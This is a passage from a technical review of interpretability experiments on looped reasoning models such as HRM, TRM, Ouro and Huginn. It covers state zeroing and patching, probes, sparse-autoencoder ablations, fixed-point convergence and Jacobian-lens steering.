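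Both runs zero z_H in segment 15 and have the same number of updates left to recover. Since zeroing erases z_H, the earlier segments can affect the last one only through z_L. If both figures come from the same puzzles, z_L must be more useful at that point in the run with repeated zeroing. A plausible reason is that in an otherwise normal run, z_L has developed alongside a nearly finished solution and may hold only what is needed to correct it. Once z_H is zeroed, those corrections would apply to an answer that no longer exists. Under repeated zeroing, z_L has developed alongside an empty z_H all along. Zeroing both states in segment 15 would test this explanation. If the drop were smaller than 26 points, that would mean the leftover z_L was doing harm.

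Zeroing either state in every segment lowers HRM's accuracy by 19.3 points, to 62.5% of cells correct. One of Rodrigues and Kang's baselines, an ordinary Transformer that makes a single pass over the puzzle, reaches 61.9% at its best checkpoint. Zeroing either state thus leaves HRM about as accurate as a model with no loop. This could be why the total drop is the same for both states, but the match to one decimal place may be a coincidence.

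The results for z_L show the problem with testing one component at a time. No single zeroing of z_L that Rodrigues and Kang tabulate lowers the score by more than a point, so each one alone suggests that the state is dispensable. Zeroing it every time lowers the score by 19.3 points. Freezing it has almost no effect, so an old z_L works nearly as well as a current one. HRM seems to need a reasonable z_L at the start of each segment, which the segment's four low-level updates can then bring up to date.

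### Mazes, and an effect that token accuracy hid

The roles look different in mazes, where the model normally produces valid paths 92.0% of the time. Swapping in z_L from another maze lowers that rate by 43 to 56 percentage points from segment 4 onwards. Swapping in another maze's z_H has almost no effect until segment 15, when it lowers the rate by 26 points. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that z_L carries the route during the run and that z_H matters mainly at the output.

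HRM also makes most of its progress on a maze early. The share of valid paths rises from 24.7% after segment 0 to 88.7% after the next segment, then levels off near 93%. Later segments have little left to improve, which explains why freezing either state has little effect and why time shifts in both directions raised the share of valid paths by less than a point.

The claim that z_L carries the route is weaker than the corresponding claim about z_H on Sudoku. A donor's route would usually run through the recipient's walls, so the share of valid paths would collapse if the model followed it. But the share would also collapse if a mismatched z_L disrupted the next update. Counting how many of the output's path cells lie on the donor's route would distinguish these explanations. The zeroing results do suggest that the model uses the content of z_L, because zeroing it in a single segment never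 lowers performance by more than 4.5 points, while using a wrong z_L lowers it by at least 43. For z_H in the last segment, zeroing does more damage than a donor state (38.5 points versus 26), so some of that damage may come from the zeros themselves.

These effects would have been easy to miss from token accuracy alone, which is the share of all 900 grid cells that are correct. When Rodrigues and Kang zeroed z_H in every segment, token accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Most of the cells are walls and open floor that the model only has to copy. The drop is about seven cells per maze on average, but a single missing cell can break a path. Accuracy on path cells fell by 2.7 points, and the share of valid paths fell by 32.5 points.

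*One Model, Two Roles* shows the same gap in a different solver. Restricting the attention of the high-level updates to a 5×5 window around each cell reduced the share of correct cells from 99.0% to 98.6%, which is within the variation between trained copies, but reduced the share of fully solved mazes from 71.0% to 55.4%. This restriction would have looked harmless if only cells had been measured. Restricting the low-level updates instead left 93.8% of cells correct but only 1.6% of mazes solved.

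### Wrong content or a broken input?

Replacing a whole state can do damage by supplying wrong information or by giving the next update an input that it can't process. *CALR* (2026), which studies language models that reason in hidden states before answering maths problems, tests these effects separately. It tests the content by inserting the states from another problem, or one fixed set of states for every problem. It tests the disruption by inserting random states of the same length or deleting the states altogether.

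*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) compares replacing the state with zeros and with random vectors of the same length in another language model that reasons in its hidden state. Zeroing hurt performance, while the random vectors did almost no harm. The paper's explanation is that zeroing destroys the transition that carries the reasoning, while a random vector of normal length preserves the local geometry. A random vector contains none of the original information, so if the model does almost as well with it, the harm from zeroing can't come mainly from losing that information, and zeroing alone would have given a misleading picture of what the state held.

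For HRM, the most useful additional replacement states would be a random state of normal length and an average state over many puzzles. If an average z_L hurt maze performance as little as zeros do, while a donor z_L still lowered the score by over 40 points, the damage from the donor state would have to come from something specific to the donor maze. If random and donor states of the same length did equal damage, the donor result would provide little evidence about routes.

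### Removing a direction that a probe can read

Random vectors can also serve as a control for smaller interventions. Removing any part of a state may do some harm, so the harm from removing a chosen part is informative only when compared with the harm from removing a random part of the same size. Rodrigues and Kang applied this control to directions found by linear probes.

Their probes could tell from z_H in the last segment whether a cell's current digit repeated another in its row, column or box, with accuracies of 88.3%, 87.8% and 87.5%. The figures for z_L were nearly the same. If few cells break a rule, always answering "no violation" would also score well. The rise in accuracy from about 74% in segment 0 is a better sign, because it means the information became easier to read as the run went on.

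A linear probe has a weight vector w, which Rodrigues and Kang scale to length 1. They then remove whatever part of the state lies along it:

z ← z − (z · w) w

After the directions a probe uses to detect rule violations are removed from the model's state, the probe gives the same value for every state. On Sudoku and mazes, removing these directions changed the results very little, and no more than removing the same number of random directions. The model's state contains information about rule violations, but the experiment found no sign that the model depends on the directions the probes use to read it.

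HRM may not use this information, but there are at least two other explanations for the result. One is redundancy. Probes trained for the same property with different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.71, which suggests that more than one direction carries the signal, so removing one may leave the others intact. Training a new probe on the altered states would show whether the information was still there. The other is self-repair, since the next update might work out the violations again from the digits and the clues.

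The probes also don't separate Sudoku's three constraints well. The weight vectors for row, column and box violations point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. The probes seem to detect that something is wrong at a cell without distinguishing row conflicts from column conflicts. In mazes, a probe can tell from either state whether the path is valid, with accuracies of 95.7% for z_H and 92.1% for z_L, even though swapping one state has a very different effect from swapping the other.

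### Fifty top features against fifty random ones

Rodrigues and Kang next tried sparse autoencoders, which might find better units than single probe directions. They encoded a state into 2,048 features, set some of them to zero, decoded the result and let the run continue. They compared zeroing the 50 features with the largest activations to zeroing 50 random ones.

| Task | Top 50 removed | Random 50 removed | p |
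|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, cells correct | −3.63 | −3.40 | 0.43 |
| Mazes, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 | 0.18 |
| ARC-AGI, coloured cells correct | +1.27 | +1.28 | 0.94 |

The top features were no more important than the random ones, with one exception among the feature counts tested on Sudoku. With 16 features, removing the top set caused a drop of 3.08 points and removing a random set caused a drop of 2.13, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003). With 32, 50 and 64 features, the difference disappeared or changed sign.

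Rodrigues and Kang also tested whether HRM's training was responsible. HRM normally learns only from the last low-level and the last high-level update in each segment, so features that matter in between might never become distinct. They trained two Sudoku models from scratch, one in the usual way and one with gradients flowing through every update within a segment, but still not between segments. On 200 puzzles, removing the top 50 features lowered the usual model's score by 1.59 points, and removing a random 50 lowered it by 1.37. For the other model, the drops were 29.64 and 29.63 points. Removing features did far more damage after the fuller training, but the choice of features still made almost no difference.

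### Is the state really distributed?

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM spreads its computation across the state and doesn't rely on a small set of important features. Their results are compatible with this. Removing one direction does almost no damage, removing 50 features does a little, and replacing the whole of z_H does an enormous amount.

Even so, the features may not have caused the loss. Decoding never reproduces a state perfectly, so accuracy can fall even if the experimenter removes nothing. Rodrigues and Kang measure losses relative to an undisturbed run, so their figures include this reconstruction error. Of the 2,048 features, 704 were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. A random set of 50 therefore contains about 44 features that are almost always zero, and removing them changes next to nothing. Yet removing random sets lowers accuracy as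 much as removing the top sets. Reconstruction error would easily explain this, as well as the nearly identical losses of 29.64 and 29.63. Encoding and decoding the state without removing any features would show how much of the loss comes from reconstruction error.

The ranking by activation may also be wrong, because a feature with a large activation isn't necessarily one that the answer depends on. Rodrigues and Kang suggest ranking features by attribution instead. This would be a good use for a linearised measure, because researchers could check its predictions straight away by removing the features.

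The features also don't correspond to anything recognisable. The one most closely linked to a Sudoku property correlated at 0.41 with box violations, but at 0.40 with another property. If the dictionary has divided the state into arbitrary pieces, finding no important pieces reflects the dictionary more than HRM. Redundancy or self-repair could make even a well-chosen set of 50 features look unimportant.

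Neither the probes nor this feature dictionary identified a small part of the state on which HRM's answers mainly depend. A distributed state is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but these experiments don't establish it.

### Freezing in a model with shared weights

*One Model, Two Roles* also froze one state of its shared-weight solver while the other continued to update. It decoded the unfrozen state after every update and counted how many cells had changed. The experiments used three trained copies for each task and 1,000 puzzles per copy.

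Freezing either state reduced accuracy to 0% on both tasks, from 55.1% on Sudoku and 71.0% on mazes. This probably follows from the wiring alone, so it is weaker evidence that each state is necessary than it appears. When z_L was frozen, the average number of changed cells in z_H across the three copies was 243, 162 and 2,349 per Sudoku, and 3,600, 900 and 2,700 per maze. These are exact multiples of the grid sizes, 81 cells for Sudoku and 900 for mazes, so the whole grid must have been changing at once.

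This should happen if the freeze starts before the first update. Every cell begins with the same vector, and the puzzle enters only through z_L. With z_L fixed at its starting value, z_H never receives the puzzle. Attention can only average identical vectors, so all cells stay identical and the grid shows a single repeated symbol. In a control version of the model that feeds the puzzle into both updates, the totals on Sudoku are not multiples of 81. Freezing z_H from the start is just as drastic, because the output head then reads a starting vector with no information about the puzzle. Rodrigues and Kang avoided this by letting the states develop before freezing them.

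The changes in z_L while z_H is frozen are more informative, since z_L still receives the puzzle. On Sudoku, they fell in all three copies, from an average of 1,258 per puzzle to 240. On mazes, they rose in all three, from an average of 1,346 to 5,277, although one copy accounts for most of the increase. Freezing z_H therefore affects what z_L does, but the direction of the effect depends on the task. *One Model, Two Roles* calls these experiments an out-of-distribution stress test, and they are better evidence that the states are linked than of what either one contains.

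### What is known about TRM's two states

For TRM, the evidence comes mostly from decoding the states and from training altered models. Asadulaev and colleagues point to a Sudoku example where z_H decodes to something like the solved grid and z_L decodes to symbols unrelated to the solution. In the solver from *One Model, Two Roles*, which is close to TRM in design, z_L decodes to a partly filled grid whose blank cells move around. This may reflect a difference between the models, or an output head trained on z_H may just reveal little about z_L.

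Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that two states work best, one for the answer and one for the reasoning that improves it. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) supports the need for a second state in TRM but gives a different reason. A version with one directly updated state solved more than 99% of its training puzzles but only 52.5% to 57.4% of the test puzzles. The paper argues that the answer state prevents this overfitting because it changes slowly and with a delay. If so, the second state could help mainly during training, and its benefit would not show that the model divides a puzzle into plans and details.

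*One Model, Two Roles* also found a benefit from two states, but only when the shared network's input indicated which state it was updating, through either the puzzle or a separate marker token. The standard two-state version solved 60.0% of Sudokus, compared with 51.1% for a single-state version and 52.1% for a two-state version that fed the puzzle equally into both updates. These results compare separately trained models, so they can't show which state holds the answer at a given moment of a run.

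Swapping whole states in TRM could show whether a state from one puzzle brings its solution into another. Miyanishi and Morimura have measured how far noise spreads from each of TRM's states, but they have not tested this. Rodrigues and Kang name TRM as a model to which their analysis should extend. It would be a particularly good test because it uses the same network to update z_H and z_L. If swapping in z_H from another Sudoku brought over that Sudoku's solution and swapping in z_L did not, separate weights could not explain the difference.

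## Why does the result depend on the step at which the state is disturbed?

Rodrigues and Kang found that zeroing z_H in HRM damages Sudoku answers more the later it happens. This is consistent with z_H holding more of the answer at each step. But an early disturbance also leaves the model more steps to recover, which alone could produce the same pattern.

If each step of a 32-step run shrinks any difference between two runs to 80% of its size, about 0.1% of a disturbance at step 2 remains at the end, compared with 64% of a disturbance at step 30. *Solve the Loop* (2026) uses this kind of assumption to bound how far a looped language model is from its fixed point after a given number of steps. It cautions that the assumption is local and that a trained block need not satisfy it. A large disturbance may push the state into another basin, in which case the difference between the runs never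 fades.

### What a settled loop hides

Many trained loops reach a fixed point before their last step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that some common tests then give no information about how the model got there. Here G(h) is one step applied to the state h with the input held fixed, and τ is the step at which the state reaches a fixed point h*.

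Once the state reaches a fixed point h*, it stays there at every later step because G(h*) = h*. Skipping some of those steps doesn't change the final state or the answer.

The Jacobian of a step depends only on the function G and on the state at which we evaluate it. The weights are shared, so G never changes, and after step τ the state doesn't change either. All the Jacobians after τ are therefore identical.

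Neither argument uses anything about the states before τ, so neither result constrains them. In the earlier one-number loop, s ← (3s − s³)/2, a run that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.98 after three steps, while a run that starts at 0.01 takes ten steps to reach 0.53. Both runs settle at 1, where the derivative is 0, so their late derivatives match even though one run took many more steps to get there.

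Real states usually come close to a fixed point without reaching it. If each late step moves the state by at most ε, and no step enlarges the difference between two states, then skipping k late steps changes the final state by at most kε. The Jacobians at late steps are also nearly equal if the derivatives vary smoothly.

Adding noise after step τ instead tests whether the model returns to h* after its state is moved away. For small noise, we can often guess the result. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* points out that rounding errors disturb every step slightly, so a loop will rarely reach a fixed point that doesn't attract nearby states. A loop that has visibly settled should therefore undo small noise, given enough steps.

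### Sixty-four models that late tests couldn't order

Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped transformers on two tasks. One was prefix parity, in which the model reports at every position whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The other was adding 1 to a binary number. The models differed in their random seed, whether the input re-entered at each step, whether they received position information, and how the number of steps was set.

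All 64 models had perfect accuracy on inputs of the lengths they were trained on. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 1, and from 0.10 to 0.95 even among models that differed only in their random seed.

Fifty of the models solved enough longer inputs for a skip test. In every one, leaving out a single step preserved every correct answer, so the test couldn't rank them. The similarity of Jacobians at successive steps ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, but neither this nor any other late measure had a rank correlation with length generalisation beyond 0.32 in either direction. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.)

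On inputs the models solved, the state changed by less than 1% per step over the last third of the run, which fits the fixed-point explanation. Zhang and colleagues note that small changes don't strictly prove that the loop pulls nearby states together, so they offer the proposition as an explanation of the results, not as a verified premise.

Skipping steps can be informative if the skipped steps are early enough. In models that work through the input from left to right, skipping one, two or four steps preserved every answer only when the skipped steps came after the model had finished. Freezing HRM's states late in a maze run has the same weakness as skipping steps late, because the model has already found most paths by then.

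### When each answer becomes final

As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues decode the answer at every position after every step. For an input of length n, they define

τ(n, i) = the first step from which the decoded answer at position i no longer changes

They compute this convergence time, τ, only for inputs that the model solves. If the largest τ stays flat as n grows, this suggests that the model uses a shortcut or refines all positions together. Logarithmic growth suggests that it combines ever larger stretches in parallel, and linear growth suggests that it works serially. To check the measure, they forced a parity model to work serially by revealing one token per step, and the largest τ rose by exactly one step per added token.

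In the harder tasks, each input token is a rearrangement of objects, and the target at position i is the combined effect of the first i tokens. The S4, A5 and S5 tasks have 24, 60 and 120 possible rearrangements. Every model that learned S4 or A5 solved positions from left to right at a nearly constant speed, as did S5 models first trained to combine pairs.

The S5 results show this particularly clearly. If a model finalises one position per step, then after 8 steps it should have solved a quarter of a 32-token input:

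| Steps run | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share expected at one position per step | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Measured accuracy | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The training schedule determines how many positions a model advances per step. S4 models trained with two steps per token advanced 0.51 positions per step, while those trained with one, half a step and a quarter of a step per token advanced 1.00, 2.00 and 4.00. The answer at position 20 therefore becomes final at about step 40, 20, 10 or 5, respectively. Disturbing position 20 at step 12 would affect an unfinished answer in the first two cases and a finished one in the other two, although the task and architecture are the same.

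Convergence time records when the decodable answer stops changing, but the computation behind that answer may have finished earlier. It also depends on where the run stops, because the final answer in one run may change in a longer one. For example, S4 models trained on a tight schedule reached 97% accuracy on 32-token inputs after 16 steps but fell to 78% after 48.

### Did convergence time predict generalisation?

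Among the parity models with equal training accuracy, the growth of τ correctly ranked one recipe's seeds by length generalisation, but there were only four seeds. The larger test used three groups of 16 models, and the models within each group differed only in random seed. Zhang and colleagues took all measurements at lengths up to 32 and correlated them with accuracy on longer inputs.

| Measure | S4, tight schedule | A5, one step per token | Parity, one step per token |
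|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at length 32 | 0.87 | – | 0.38 |
| Share finished at length 32 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of successive states | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of successive Jacobians | −0.61 | −0.79 | 0.11 |
| Path independence | 0.31 | −0.66 | 0.21 |

The early measures did best in all three groups, though the margin over the late ones is small for A5. The share finished is also close to ordinary accuracy at length 32. Some of these models hadn't fully learned the task, unlike the 64 models in the first experiment, so part of the result may be that models which do badly at the training length also do badly beyond it. The comparison doesn't include ordinary accuracy at length 32, which would show how much the new measure adds. The main text also gives the test lengths for the outcome as 64 and 128, but the appendix gives 32 and 64, and 32 is a training length.

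The late measures were informative in the A5 group, where models whose successive states were more alike generalised worse. This similarity separated the better half of the models from the worse half almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues explain that the measure distinguishes models that are still computing from models that have collapsed. They add that late measures are uninformative among models that use the same mechanism, but the Jacobian's correlation of −0.61 on S4 is hard to reconcile with that claim.

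The training schedule may explain S4. It allows 8 steps at length 32, so a model that processes two positions per step finishes only half of the input. If the Jacobians came from runs of that length, the loop hadn't settled, and the proposition doesn't apply. A "late" measure is uninformative because the state has stopped changing, which may not be true in the last steps of a short run.

### Path independence as a rival predictor

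In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) had proposed a different predictor, path independence, which means that a model ends in the same state wherever it starts. They argued that, among models that fit their training data, path-independent ones make better use of extra steps.

Their score is computed by running the model on two inputs until both settle, then restarting each input from the other's final state. If each returns to its own earlier fixed point, the score is 1. In this report's terms, the test is donor patching of the whole state followed by a long run, and a score of 1 means the model recovers from every such patch.

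Anil and colleagues found a strong correlation between this score and accuracy on harder problems. They also tested the connection by changing the training, which gives better evidence than a correlation alone. On prefix parity, training with random starting states and random numbers of steps improved generalisation, while penalising path independence reduced it.

But in the three groups above, path independence was never the best predictor, and on A5 its correlation was negative. The original hypothesis concerns models that have learned their training task, so these results don't refute it. Many of the A5 models hadn't learned theirs, and a model can collapse to the same useless state from every starting state. Anil and colleagues also tested with many more steps than in training, whereas Zhang and colleagues set the number of steps by the training schedule's rule.

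### Damage by position and step

Decoding shows when an answer becomes readable but not whether later positions depend on it. To test for this dependence, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position and one step with a resampled state, let the remaining steps run, and recorded which answers changed. They repeated this over a grid of positions and steps in two models.

No position before the disturbed one changed in any of the 72 cells of the grid. This is probably because the main models use causal attention, where each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. A disturbance then can't affect earlier positions, whatever the model has learned. The models have no position encoding, so without causal attention they would treat the input as an unordered set and couldn't compute the answers.

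The damage to later positions is more informative. Corrupting an earlier position damaged later positions that the model had not yet finished, but not those it had. For example, suppose a model solves one position per step and we corrupt position 8 after step 10. Positions 9 and 10 keep their answers, but position 11 and later positions can go wrong. If we corrupted position 8 after step 15 instead, positions 9 through 15 would keep their answers.

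The boundary between immune and vulnerable positions moved at the speed that Zhang and colleagues had measured by decoding. This is good evidence that the decoded progress reflects real dependence between positions. It also means a map of influence made at one step can be badly wrong about another, because the same position can affect every position after it early in the run but only itself later.

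The researchers patched the parts of the block separately and traced most of the spread between positions to attention in the first layer. They also confirmed that weight edits can't target particular steps. When they perturbed weights that gradients had suggested were important during a certain range of steps, the damage was no greater inside that range than outside it.

### Self-repair and permanent loss

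The same experiment shows what happens to a finished answer after someone corrupts the state that stores it. Zhang and colleagues call this self-damage, and they averaged it over positions that the model had already finished:

| Model | Self-damage |
|---|---|
| A5, one step per token | 0.02 |
| S4, tight schedule | 0.95 |
| S4, half a step per token | 0.96 |
| S5, after practice on pairs | 0.99 |

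The high values are about as high as possible, since a random permutation is wrong with probability 23/24 (0.96) on S4 and 119/120 (0.99) on S5. The S4 and S5 models apparently compute each answer once, store it and never check it again. The A5 model was the only model probed that repaired itself, restoring a corrupted answer within about one step.

Donor patching confirmed the difference. The experimenters took the states of the finished positions from a run on input A and inserted them into a run on input B at step 16. The S4 model kept A's answers at 97% to 100% of those positions. The A5 model kept them at 2% and returned to B's answers at 99%.

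The A5 model's finished states could matter to later positions during the run and still seem irrelevant at the end, because the model had the information it needed to rebuild what the patch removed. Someone who looked only at the final output would conclude that the S4 model stores its answers in these states and mistakenly conclude that the A5 model doesn't.

Recording the answer after every step helps to show whether the model repaired the damage or the disturbed state didn't matter. If the damage appears and then vanishes, the model has repaired it. If the repair takes less than one step, the recorded answers won't show the damage, so the experimenter has to look between the layers of the block or replace the state again at every later step. This may be the case for HRM's low-level state on Sudoku, since zeroing it in every segment did far more damage than zeroing it in any single segment.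 However, repeated replacement gives the model an unfamiliar input many times, which could itself cause damage.

### Following a chain of facts

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) also patched states by position and step, using small looped models that learn artificial facts. A typical task resembles "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", where the model must find John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono. The researchers corrupted the part of the input that identifies the first person, then restored the clean state at one position and depth.

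For pairs of facts that the model had never combined in training, restoring the state helped at every layer of the first pass through the loop. The later passes could then use the same weights to look up the second fact. In an ordinary Transformer, the intermediate result (the first person) became readable only near the last layers, too late for the second lookup. Since the ordinary model did eventually contain this result, the timing was what mattered.

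Models trained on chains of up to 40 facts seemed to solve chains of 80, but a different experiment showed that they were using a shortcut. Kohli and colleagues replaced the states of one 60-fact chain, one at a time, with states from another. The replacements had large effects mainly near the end of the chain. The model was guessing the answer from the last few relations, which often revealed it in that dataset, without following the rest. The researchers rebuilt the dataset so that this shortcut no longer worked.

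Their models also show why a stable output is a poor sign that the computation is finished. The predicted probabilities could barely change from one step to the next while the prediction was still very uncertain, so a rule that stopped the loop when the probabilities settled often stopped it too early. With many more steps, the margin in favour of the right answer peaked and then shrank.

### Do large looped language models settle?

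Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to models with at most 25 million parameters on tasks that have a correct answer at every position. Ouro and Huginn are much larger and process ordinary text, and they differ from each other in whether their states settle.

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models for 128 passes on school maths problems and measured how quickly each layer's state approached its state in the last pass. Huginn and the two other models that receive their input again on every pass settled quickly, but the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro kept drifting. Untrained 12-layer models settled only if they received the input again, and even then they did not settle if they used Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers. Ouro's drift therefore seems to come at least partly from its architecture.

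About 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. Some cycled through several states and others drifted slowly. A long system prompt raised the share to 0.14%. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds for this classification by eye, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The fixed-point proposition therefore applies to Huginn's late steps but not to Ouro's, so skipping a pass or comparing Jacobians between passes may still be informative in Ouro. Similar behaviour in successive passes does not show that the states have converged. Blayney and colleagues prove that attention patterns must stabilise if the states do, but Ouro's patterns were similar over eight passes while its states were still drifting.

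Even in Huginn, tokens settle at different steps, and later tokens sometimes settle before earlier ones. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as settled once its state changes by less than 2% per step from then on. The rank correlation between a token's position and its settling step was only 0.14, so Huginn doesn't show the steady left-to-right progress of the S4 models. The two results are compatible because ordinary text doesn't require each position to wait for the one before it. Noise at step 10 could therefore hit one token in the middle of its computation and another that settled several steps earlier. Averaging over tokens at a fixed step mixes these cases, but sorting the results by each token's settling step would separate them.

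Huang and colleagues also describe an intervention that changes which step's states a token reads. At each step, a token normally reads the attention keys and values that earlier tokens computed at that same step. The intervention replaces these with the keys and values from the earlier tokens' last step. Huginn's accuracy on maths problems hardly changes, but Ouro's collapses at four passes. In Huginn, later tokens evidently don't have to read the earlier tokens' intermediate states. The earlier tokens still had to pass through those states to reach their final ones, so the result doesn't show that the early steps are unnecessary.

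The result also depends on how the model was trained. A 1.6-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues trained with a fixed number of steps dropped from 50.6% to 21.2% on the maths problems under the same intervention. In a related test with five steps, the replacement raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 21% when the training gradient had passed through every step and by at most 3% when it had passed through only the last two.

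The loop's position in the model may also matter. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, swapped the order of layers in the middle of several language models with 24 layers of computation. This did far more damage to a model made entirely of four layers repeated six times than to an ordinary model. A model with separate layers before and after its loop was about as robust as the ordinary one. Ouro resembles the fragile design and Huginn the robust one, although Kapl and colleagues tested neither. The fragile model also had only four distinct layers, compared with 12 in the robust looped model, so the loop's position may not fully explain the difference.

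This fragility is compatible with the skip tests, because each layer of a settled loop can have its own fixed point. Every layer still receives its usual input when a whole pass is skipped, but swapping two layers gives each an input that normally goes to a different layer.

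## Do directions found with Jacobians change what large looped language models say?

Moving the hidden state along directions found with Jacobians changes the output of both Ouro and Huginn, but the point in the run where an edit works differs between the two models. The evidence comes from the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 for ordinary language models. The lens uses an averaged derivative to find a direction in the hidden state for each word. Researchers then move the state a finite distance along that direction to test whether the output changes.

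### From a word to a direction

A language model's output head scores each token by multiplying the normalised final state by a matrix W, which has one row u for each token. To apply the same head to an earlier layer, the lens first averages the Jacobian from that layer to the final one, over many prompts and over all pairs of positions in which the later state comes at or after the earlier one:

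J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an earlier state h by J and passing the result to the output head gives a ranking of words. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies the output head to h directly. For editing, the lens gives each token the direction

d = Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖

A researcher can add a word's direction d to the state h (h ← h + αd), remove it (h ← h − (h · d)d), or swap it for another word's direction by moving the part of h along d onto that direction.

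Suppose the state is (1, 3) and J maps any state (a, b) to (2b, a). The output head takes the score for "Italy" from the first number and the score for "boot" from the second. The logit lens gives Italy 1 and boot 3, while the Jacobian lens gives Italy 6 and boot 1. The direction for Italy is (0, 1), so adding 1 to the state's second number should raise Italy's Jacobian lens score by 2, and setting that number to 0 should reduce it to 0.

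*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that if we add the same small change to every position in every prompt, the averaged Jacobian gives the average change in a word's score exactly to first order, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. The lens direction is therefore the best small change for raising the word's score on average, though on a particular prompt it may do little or even lower the score.

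Reading a state with J requires more justification, because J then multiplies the whole state rather than a small change to it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the states follow a Gaussian distribution, J is also the slope of the best linear prediction of the average future final state. Real states aren't exactly Gaussian, and no linear prediction can reproduce a curved function. In Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, the errors from both problems shrank as the layer got closer to the output, which may explain why the lens gives poor readings in early layers. Yan and colleagues also found that a few pairs of positions dominate the average, and that using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest derivatives improved the readings.

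### Fitting the lens to a loop

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, by Wang and Reid (2026), applies the lens to the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro and to Huginn at 16 steps. For comparison, it covers Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 separate layers. Wang and Reid unrolled the loops so that each execution of a layer had its own Jacobian. They fitted every lens on the same 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia, leaving out the first 16 positions of each passage.

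Loops create several ways to get wrong results without an error message. A standard recorder keeps only the last execution of each layer. Huginn's code can run all its steps without tracking gradients, which makes every Jacobian through the loop exactly zero.

At first, Wang and Reid computed all Jacobians to the model's final state. In Ouro, the resulting lens gave only punctuation for the first three passes. This came from the choice of target. When they instead fitted a separate lens to the end of each pass, they got meaningful words from the second pass on.

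They followed one concept closely, using the riddle "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is...". The prompt never mentions Italy. In Ouro's first pass, the lens gives words such as "boots" and "footwear", and in the second it gives "Italy". Wang and Reid then took a state that contained Italy, multiplied it by the averaged Jacobian to a later state that also contained Italy, and checked whether the concept was still readable in the result:

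| Route | Layers apart | Similarity of predicted and actual state (cosine) | Italy readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of a pass to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of pass 2 to middle of pass 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

Distance alone can't explain the failure, because the concept survives 39 layers in Qwen even though the predicted state as a whole is less accurate there. Wang and Reid attribute it to Ouro's training, which applies the output head at the end of every pass. Each pass has to convert its conclusions into a form the head can use to predict the next token, and the following pass has to convert that form back into concepts. They say that the boundary between passes destroys the concept and that the next pass derives it again.

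Ouro receives its input only once, so anything the third pass uses to arrive at Italy must already be in the state at the end of the second pass, at some position. "Destroys" is therefore too strong if it means that the information is lost. The test shows that one averaged linear map can't reproduce the conversion. If the conversion varies from prompt to prompt, a Jacobian computed for this riddle alone might still reproduce it. The test also covers only one concept in one riddle.

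### Huginn's short reach

In Huginn, each lens works only for states in the last one or two steps before its target. When the prompt asks for the capital of the country known for sushi, the lens aimed at step 4 ranks Tokyo first at steps 2 and 3. The lens aimed at step 8 ranks it first at step 7, the lens aimed at step 12 at steps 10 and 11, and the lens aimed at the final output at steps 14 and 15. Together, the lenses show that Tokyo is present from early in the run to the end.

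With only these four lenses, the number of readable concepts seemed to grow over the run. Wang and Reid traced this apparent increase to uneven spacing, since the later states they measured were closer to their lens's target. When they added a lens for every step, the number stayed roughly flat through the middle of the loop.

Huginn's lenses are also almost interchangeable. The averaged Jacobians to steps 8 and 12 have a cosine similarity of 0.9991 when both are measured from the same number of steps before their target. If the distances differ by one step, the similarity drops to 0.43. Wang and Reid attribute the match to Huginn using the same weights at every step. But Ouro also shares its weights, and its matching maps have an average similarity of only 0.885, rising to 0.988 between the last two passes. Most of Huginn's states settle, and a step's Jacobian then stops changing, so a near-perfect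 match is to be expected. Whatever the cause, a lens fitted at one settled step can be reused at the others.

### The eleven experiments

Wang and Reid repeated eleven kinds of experiment from the original work on all three models:

| Experiment | Measure | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | swapped-in word reaches the top five | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Introspection | model names an added concept | none | 31% | 0 of 97 |
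| Summoning | absent concept becomes readable | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Two-hop swap | answer follows the swapped concept | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Flexible generalisation | answer follows the swapped concept | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Directed modulation | topic readable when told to focus / suppress | 0.38 / 0.07 | 0.77 / 0.26 | 0.28 / 0.19 |
| Language selectivity | gain in readability when the language matters | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
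| Line-count selectivity | count readable when asked / never asked | 0.09 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Ignition | width of the transition (smaller is sharper) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
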